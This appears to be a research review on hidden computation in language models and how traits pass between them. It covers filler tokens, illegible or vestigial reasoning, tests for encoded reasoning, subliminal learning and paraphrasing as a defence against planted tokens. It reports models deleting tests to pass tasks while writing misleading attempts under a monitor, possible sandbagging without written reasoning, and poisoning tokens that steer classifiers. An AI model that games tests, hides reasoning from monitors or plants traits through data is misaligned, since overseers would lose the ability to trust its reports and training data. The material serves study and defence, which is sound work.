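Filler tokens are tokens with no bearing on the problem, such as dots or "1 2 3", supplied in place of reasoning. They can help because each layer of the network, when processing a token, can use the previous layer's results for earlier tokens. Extra tokens therefore let the network do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain of calculations, because every chain still has to fit within the same number of layers. Written reasoning removes this limit because each intermediate result the model writes down goes back in at the first layer, so the next step can use all the layers again.

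Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a model can learn to use filler in this way. They gave a small four-layer model a list of number strings and asked whether there were any three whose digits added up to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. A list of 12 strings has 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. The model can add up different pairs at different filler dots at the same time, and its next layer can then check whether a third string completes any of these pairs.

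With lists of six, the model could learn the task with or without dots. With lists of 12, it was right 100% of the time with dots. Without them, it was right 66% of the time, which was close to guessing, even though that version had trained for five times as many steps.

Learning to use the dots was hard. Half of the training examples had to contain written sums of pairs, which showed the model how to split the problem into independent parts. When Pfau and colleagues trained the model on dots alone, with lists of 14 items, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. When the written examples used steps that depended on earlier steps, as people's written reasoning usually does, the model failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs. Earlier tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had also found no benefit from filler, so Pfau and colleagues thought language models of the time were unlikely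 to benefit from it.

### Filler in newer models

Later models do gain from filler. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer 907 fairly easy competition maths problems without reasoning first. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right. With the numbers from 1 to 300 in the prompt between the problem and the answer, it got 51%. Dots, placeholder Latin text and repeating the problem five times all worked about as well. The earliest model with a measurable gain from filler or repetition was Claude 3 Opus, so the ability had existed for some time before anyone noticed it.

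The effect varied a lot between models. The table shows the percentage of generated arithmetic problems that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Nothing added | Counting to 100 | Problem given ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
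| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

Counting as filler made Gemini 3 Pro perform much worse, but repeating the problem made it perform much better. A model that fails with one kind of filler may therefore still be able to use another.

Greenblatt's prompt said that the filler numbers were there to give the model space to process the problem. Removing that explanation hardly changed Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems, and neither did calling the numbers distractors. These results count against the idea that the filler simply signals to the model that accuracy matters.

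Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (*Reading Between the Dots*, 2026) tested open-weight models on other kinds of question. One kind asked the model to add two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Another asked for a particular letter in a name that the model first had to work out, such as the capital of an Indian state. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with filler.

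| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | 54 → 72 | not reported | not reported |
| Sum of two facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 | 39 → 48 |
| Letter in a name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 | not reported |
| Chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 | 31 → 46 |

DeepSeek V3 had shown no clear gain on Greenblatt's arithmetic task, so a poor result on one task doesn't show that a model can't use filler. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected, because a token can only draw on the text before it.

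In most of these tests the experimenters supplied the filler, but Kimi K2.5 could also write its own. When Brauer and colleagues showed it examples and told it not to reason in words, it produced the filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 39%, and counting to 25 raised it to 46%.

### Reading what the dots conceal

Every answer in these tests had the same dots, so the dots themselves carried no information. Brauer and colleagues looked for the calculation inside the network with the logit lens, a method that converts the internal numbers at any layer into the token they would produce if that layer were the last. On sums of two facts, the first fact appeared over the early dots, the second over later ones, and the total in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts usually still appeared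 but the total did not, so the error was usually in the addition.

To check that the model used these values, the researchers took two questions that asked it to add the same number to different facts, and copied the internal state at the dots from one question into the other. In 13% of cases the model then gave the exact answer to the question the state was copied from, and in many more that answer became much more likely.

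Filler nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the equations, even though each equation depends on the one before. The computation was "parallel" in the sense that the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as without filler, but spread over many tokens. Filler evidently made a short chain of steps more reliable, but it did not raise the limit on the chain's length.

An auditor who doesn't know the intermediate values can often recover them. Brauer and colleagues gave another model the 50 tokens that stood out most in the first model's internal numbers, without the question or the answer, and asked what the first model had been thinking about. The better of their two judges found the values in 82–94% of correctly answered examples. Every intermediate value in these tasks fit in a word or a number, and none of the models was concealing anything. An intention to deceive might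 be much harder to find.

### How much reasoning filler can replace

Roger's experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet also tested whether reasoning text helps merely by giving the model room for more computation before it answers. He trained a copy of the base model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering each maths problem, and it did poorly. 3,000 numbers may be too many, since Claude Opus 4 did worse on Greenblatt's competition problems with 3,000 than with 300. The model may also have needed more training to use the numbers well. But even the best results with filler fall far short of ordinary reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved about 91% of the same competition problems when it could reason in words, and counting improved its score only about an eighth as much as reasoning did.

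In its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model "can benefit to a limited extent" from filler such as "1 2 3". This implies that some of a model's computation during extended reasoning may be unrelated to what it writes. Anthropic considers this risk much lower than that of a model hiding its reasoning in a code, because the hidden computation has to be almost entirely parallel.

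That should make a long plan hard to carry out, but some harmful acts don't need one. Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging, for example, may not require much sequential reasoning. A model that only had to decide whether it was being tested, and do slightly worse if so, might not need to write any of that down.

### Reasoning that has outlived its use

Biddulph (2025) argues in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* that training often doesn't remove text that does nothing. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including parts that had no effect on the result. A model can therefore learn to repeat a useless remark because it happened to accompany right answers. A passage that was once useful can also remain after the model has learned to get the answer without it.

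In Biddulph's main example, from *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge loan applications by a simple rule, such as approving every Canadian. The model learned the rule, but its reasoning rarely mentioned nationality and instead discussed other details of the application. At Biddulph's request, Arditi then made the trained model decide without reasoning. The table shows how often its decisions followed the rule.

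| Condition | Decisions that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| With reasoning | 99.5% |
| No reasoning, original prompt | 73.6% |
| No reasoning, prompt changed to ask only for a decision | 81.3% |

Biddulph concludes that the reasoning was mostly a leftover and attributes the remaining drop to the unfamiliar situation. The difference between the two prompts supports this, because the model wrote no reasoning in either case and still did 8 points better when the prompt matched what it had to do, but that leaves 18 points unexplained. Biddulph mentions in a footnote that a model could also put some sign in its reasoning when the applicant is Canadian and look for the sign when it decides. Deleting the reasoning would also remove such a code.

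Text left over from earlier in training can also look like deliberate concealment. In an OpenAI experiment that Biddulph discusses, a model could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. When training rewarded only the result, the model wrote a short, open plan to delete them. When a monitor also penalised it for stating such plans, it wrote what looked like a long attempt to solve the problem, then deleted the tests anyway. Biddulph at first assumed that the long text contained a hidden plan. He now thinks the model had probably started by trying to solve the problems, and that nothing in training discouraged it from continuing to write the attempts. Someone could test this guess by removing the attempt and checking whether the model still deletes the tests.

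Penalising long reasoning would probably remove most leftover filler. Biddulph advises against the penalty because it would also reward a model for packing more reasoning into fewer tokens.

### Words that make no sense

The best-known illegible reasoning text comes from OpenAI's o3 model, which sometimes wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In a 2025 paper on training models not to scheme, Schoen and colleagues compared how often such words appeared in the model's reasoning and in ordinary web text. According to the discussion of a 2026 essay, *the unintelligibility is ours*, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the model's reasoning as in web text. The odd words were more common when the model answered difficult science questions than when it took tests for scheming, so they weren't just a reaction to those tests.

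One of the paper's authors later examined versions of o3 saved before its safety training and found that they lacked the extreme repetition, although some words had already acquired new meanings. The repetition therefore probably came from safety training, which makes it less likely that the model invented it to solve problems. The new meanings still matter because a monitor that takes such words in their usual sense will misunderstand the reasoning, even if the model is not using a code.

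It is unclear how common the problem is in other models. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) scored reasoning text for illegibility, with higher scores for less legible text. The same discussion quotes scores of 4.59 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for smaller models distilled from R1. The small difference between R1-Zero and R1 is surprising because DeepSeek had trained R1 on readable examples partly to correct R1-Zero's unclear writing. Some participants doubted the result for R1 because they had used it heavily and found its reasoning nearly always readable. Others replied that developers may train their models to write readable reasoning without saying so, in which case readable reasoning is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does by itself.

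The essay looks at a milder case, DeepSeek V3.2, which writes in an increasingly clipped style as it works through a long puzzle. The abbreviations often save no tokens, which suggests they are not the start of a compressed private language, even though DeepSeek penalised long reasoning during training. In a puzzle about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. One passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the full words.

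One of the occasional Chinese phrases in such text contained a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese by its pronunciation. The model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the error from human writing. This is good evidence that the clipped style imitates people's hasty notes, at least in the samples the essay examines. It is weaker evidence that the text isn't a code, since a code meant to hide something wouldn't need to save tokens.

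### Deleting, replacing and paraphrasing

An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by changing the suspicious text in three ways and measuring the model's accuracy after each change. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this method that works on the whole reasoning text. The table shows the results expected under each explanation.

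| What the text is doing | Delete it | Replace it with unrelated text of equal length | Paraphrase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | Worse | Worse | Same |
| Providing room to compute | Worse | Same | Same |
| Nothing, because it is a leftover | Same | Same | Same |
| Carrying a code | Worse | Worse | Worse |

The replacement must have the same number of tokens as the original, or the model will have more or less room to compute. As a control of this kind, the 2023 sycophancy experiment used a randomly chosen opening sentence, which did not help the model.

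Instead of counting correct answers, Liu and colleagues use the probability that the model gives to its original answer. For deletion and replacement, the score is:

score = (log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′)

Here p is the probability after the original reasoning and p′ is the probability after the change. If the probability falls from 90% to 10%, the score is 0.91, and if it doesn't change, the score is 0. But a fall from 99% to 90% scores 0.83, which is almost as high even though the fall is much smaller. The score is therefore a good way to detect that a change had some effect, but a poor measure of the effect's size. Accuracy is easier to interpret if the experimenter can run enough questions.

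They tested the method on copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open-weight model, which they had trained to have known faults. One copy reasoned in a code, another wrote reasoning about an unrelated task, and a third received the answer in advance and wrote a justification for it. Paraphrasing exposed the code, replacement exposed the unrelated reasoning, and deletion exposed the justification. However, the effect of paraphrasing was clearest early in training and tended to fade, so a developer who tested only the finished model might miss a code. The faults were also much more clear-cut than any likely to arise by accident, since a real passage might mix useful reasoning with leftover text.

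Replacement text can also lower accuracy itself. When Brauer and colleagues scrambled the order of their counting or alphabet filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the single-fact task levelled off about 10% lower than with the ordered versions. An experimenter who replaced a row of dots with random words might see a similar drop and wrongly conclude that the dots had contained a code. Trying several replacements, including orderly ones such as counting, would reduce this risk.

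Roger's experiments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet effectively cover all three tests, but they retrain the model instead of editing its reasoning directly. Training on empty reasoning or on counting reduced accuracy, while training on paraphrases barely did, which is the pattern expected of ordinary reasoning. For the loan model, the published result covers only deletion. Replacing its reasoning with an equally long discussion of another application would show how much of the 18-point drop came from having no text, and paraphrasing would show whether any of it came from losing a signal hidden in the wording.

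## Paraphrasing training data to remove signals its content does not mention

Developers often train a model on text written by another model, and the form of that text could pass on signals that a person checking the data would not notice. One possible defence is to paraphrase the data before training. Evidence so far suggests that paraphrasing can weaken these signals but doesn't reliably remove them, and that a paraphraser with a trait of its own can add that trait to the data.

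### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. A model that loved owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The experimenters give one model, the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loves a certain animal. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation.
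2. They ask the teacher to continue thousands of short lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without showing it the teacher's system prompt.
5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report that student models trained on numbers from a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems. Cloud and colleagues trained teachers to behave badly in general, and these teachers passed on the bad behaviour through numbers too, even after the experimenters removed numbers with negative associations. *Beyond Owls* (2026)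 found that skill at counting letters and a tendency to cheat on tasks can also transfer, but that whether they did depended on the exact setup.

Training on numbers from any teacher might change a model's favourite animal, so the experiment needs a control. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from a teacher with no stated preference. Across five small open-weight models, the average probability of naming the target animal rose by 0.03 percentage points in the control and by 3.0 points when the teacher had the preference. The difference therefore came from the teacher's preference, but it was small on this measure, which averages over the whole of training. It ranged from 9.1 points in one model to slightly below zero in another.

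### What one training step does

Cloud and colleagues proved that a simple version of this effect follows from how training works. Suppose the teacher and the student start with identical weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A small change to the weights, d_T, gives the teacher its trait. The student then takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any subject at all, which changes its weights by d_S. The theorem says that

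d_S · d_T ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding up the results. If the total is positive, the student has moved partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. It can't move in the opposite direction. The reason is easiest to see when training minimises half the squared difference between the two models' outputs. For small changes,

d_S · d_T ≈ η × average of (teacher's output − student's output)²

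where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A square is never negative, so neither is the total.

A toy model has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Its answer to a number question is a + b, and its liking for owls is a. Raising a to 0.1 creates the teacher, which answers 0.1, while the student keeps the original weights and answers 0. Both weights affect the answer equally, so one training step on the teacher's answer, with a learning rate of 0.5, raises each of the student's weights to 0.05. The student now gives the teacher's answer and has half the teacher's liking for owls. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005, which matches 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.

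The shared starting point matters because it gives each weight the same role in both models. If the student's number answers depended on b and a third weight, c, the student could learn to answer 0.1 without changing a.

The theorem covers one small training step, while real training takes many, and it doesn't predict the size of the effect. The owl-loving teacher also got its preference from a system prompt, which doesn't change any weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) help explain how such a preference reaches the student in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it generated the student's training numbers, the effect on the student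 nearly disappeared.

Their results also suggest why different models rarely pass traits to each other. Adding a model's own vector for a trait usually made it better at predicting text written by a copy of itself with that trait. But adding the vectors of OLMo, another open-weight model, to OLMo itself made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written with the same traits. Training on Qwen's numbers would therefore not push OLMo toward those traits.

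### Why this is not a message

Subliminal learning can occur without a sender who wants to convey something or training that rewards a code, whereas a hidden message requires at least one of these. The experimenters gave the teacher a preference but never asked it to encode that preference in the numbers. The teacher and student had no agreed code, and the student's ability to pick up the preference depended on its starting weights.

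A person or a model that reads the numbers finds little or no trace of the preference. Measuring the steganographic gap would probably miss it too, because the effect appears after training on thousands of lists, not when a model reads one. Other methods may still recover the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) optimises text to find a description of the effect, instead of relying on someone to read the data.

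Content is harder to separate from other signals in ordinary prose. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday questions, and the experimenters remove any answer that refers to its preference. The preference can then pass between different base models. However, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and language models could often identify the preference from the remaining answers. At least part of the signal was therefore in the content.

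### When a trait transfers

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, a lightweight training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern with 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats. A student with the smallest possible add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, however, the trait transferred strongly to both kinds of student, which suggests that LoRA makes the effect easier to produce but isn't required for it.

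Whether a transferred trait shows up in testing also depends on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student later mentioned wolves in 98% of answers under the same system prompt, but in only 13% with no system prompt. A developer who tested the student without that prompt could easily conclude that nothing had transferred.

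These results make it hard to judge a dataset by itself, because the same numbers can be nearly harmless in one training run and have a large effect in another.

### Rewording the data

Paraphrasing can do little to remove a signal from a list of numbers, because a faithful rewrite has to keep the numbers. The prompts that ask for the numbers are easier to reword. In 2025, Schrodi and colleagues found that a teacher's trait transferred less when the student's prompts were paraphrases of the ones the teacher had answered. This fits the finding that the trait is tied to the surrounding text.

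Yanagisawa and colleagues also reworded only the prompts, but used maths problems that the teacher had solved step by step. Traits still transferred in many of the model and animal combinations they tried. In both experiments the student learned from the teacher's original answers, so neither tests what happens when the answers are reworded.

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tried several ways to pass on maths skill without also passing on an unwanted preference for an animal. Paraphrasing the training data was not one of the two methods they found effective. Those were repeating a smaller set of examples more times and inoculation prompting, which adds the system prompt that causes the trait to the training examples. Some signals survive paraphrasing, particularly when they are partly in the content.

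Gisler and colleagues instead tested whether the paraphraser itself can be the source of a trait. They had a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, such as one about a software update. Its system prompt said that it loved a particular animal. Another model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the experimenters kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words associated with the animal. They then trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the remaining paraphrases.

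For comparison, they trained another copy on paraphrases that GPT-4.1 nano wrote without the system prompt. The table shows how many percentage points more often the first student chose the animal than this copy did. In the last column, the original sentences insulted the animal.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 | not tested |
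| Elephant | 2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | not tested |

The result for owls could be due to chance. The effect was clear for dolphins and eagles, and it was about as strong when the student had trained on sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies". Hostile sentences paraphrased without the system prompt had no significant effect on the student's preference, so frequent mention of dolphins doesn't explain this.

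Manual checks found seven paraphrases for dolphins that softened the insults. These were 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases, probably too few to explain a rise of 18 points. But no one checked whether the paraphrases in general were faithful, so slight differences in meaning might still have contributed.

The experiment shows that a faithful paraphrase can carry a trait of the model that wrote it. This risk should be greatest when the paraphraser and the student share a base model, as they did here. Gisler and colleagues did not test a paraphraser from another model family. The experiment doesn't show that paraphrasing fails to remove a trait from someone else's text, because the original sentences had no such trait.

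### One word tied to a label

Training data can also contain a much cruder signal. Suppose someone is training a classifier to tell good film reviews from bad ones, and all the good reviews, and none of the bad ones, happen to come from a website that adds a date. The classifier can get every training example right by detecting the date, which is a content-free pattern.

*Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tested how easily tokens added to training data can steer a model's output and whether paraphrasing the data prevents it. The models came from three families: Meta's LLaMA-3, Apple's OpenELM and Snowflake's Arctic. The four datasets were film reviews (IMDB), financial texts (Financial Classification), common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA) and short biographies (Bias in Bios). One added token per example was enough to steer a model's output,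 and paraphrasing was only a "partial defense".

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, give more detail on experiments with the same models and datasets. In one experiment, they added one date to each training example with a particular label. They then added a date to all 25,000 test examples, whatever their true label, and counted the classifier's predictions.

| Classifier | Predicted label 0 | Predicted label 1 |
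|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Trained with dates on label 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Trained with dates on label 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

The date determined about 98% of the predictions. Unlike subliminal learning, this effect doesn't require a shared base model, because the pattern is in the data and any model can learn it.

Mateos Salles and colleagues measured the effect of paraphrasing using a smaller classifier, DistilBERT, and film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They added tokens to the training reviews, had Llama 3 or Qwen2 paraphrase the reviews, and trained the classifier on the paraphrases. Adding a token to a test review then pushed the prediction away from the true label 18.8% of the time, compared with 50.1% without paraphrasing.

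Paraphrasing may have worked better than it appears from those figures. With two equally common labels, a token that always forces the same label makes half the predictions wrong, so a rate of 50.1% could mean that the token almost always determined the label. After paraphrasing, the rate stayed between about 18% and 22% for every kind of token, even though the share of tokens that survived ranged from 3% to 21%. A classifier trained on paraphrases of clean reviews got about 24% of ordinary reviews wrong. If the measure includes mistakes that the token didn't cause, they could account for much of the remaining 18.8%.

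Paraphrasing worked much less well in other tests. A paraphraser keeps whatever it treats as part of the meaning. When the experimenters added "Argentina" to a short review of a film biography, the paraphrase included the phrase "biographical movie about Argentina". In eight combinations of paraphraser, dataset and added words, more than 75% of the added words remained after paraphrasing, and they changed between 62% and 85% of predictions. Programs that correct grammar also left most of the added words in place.

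A low survival rate can also be misleading. Google's Gemma models seemed to remove the added words well, but Mateos Salles (2026) explains in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* that they often produced incomplete text instead of a paraphrase, losing much of the review along with the added words.

### Paraphrasing, filtering or a different base model

Even a competent paraphrase can make training data less useful. When Mateos Salles and colleagues trained classifiers on paraphrased reviews without any added tokens and tested them on original ones, DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 76.1%. DialoGPT's fell from 78.7% to 59.4%, but returned to 78.6% when the test reviews were also paraphrased, so it had evidently adapted to the paraphraser's style. The largest Arctic model tested lost no accuracy. The labels only recorded whether a review was favourable, which is easy to preserve in a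 paraphrase. A worked solution or a loan summary contains more details that a paraphrase could lose.

Filtering leaves the remaining examples unchanged, but it requires recognising the bad ones. Removing examples that mention the trait doesn't stop subliminal learning, since the number lists had already passed a filter that allowed only numbers. Filtering works much better on the crude signal. Someone can count how often each word appears with each label and remove any word that nearly always appears with one label. Few words in ordinary datasets predict a label that well, so a planted one should stand out. Counting single words would miss a cue that takes a different form each time.

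Developers can also change how the student trains, but the evidence on this conflicts. Yanagisawa and colleagues added a penalty, strongest early in training, for letting the student's predictions drift from those of its base model. On the maths data, the penalty cut the average rise in the probability of naming the animal from 3.3 points to 0.9, while the gain in maths accuracy only fell from 23.0 points to 22.2. Feng and colleagues found that several other penalties for changing the model too much made transfer stronger. Both results could be right because the penalties differed, but a developer can't assume that a penalty of this kind will help. Some other methods, as *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out, work only if the developer already knows which trait to block, but paraphrasing doesn't require that knowledge.

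Choosing a student with a different base model from the teacher's also keeps all the detail in the data. For number lists, this is probably the best protection. Feng and colleagues found some transfer between base models, but it was weak. This isn't always possible, because a developer may want to improve a model using its own output, or may have only one base model that is good enough. In that case, a paraphraser from another family at least avoids adding a trait through shared weights. A different base model doesn't protect against a word tied to a label, which all three model families learned to use.
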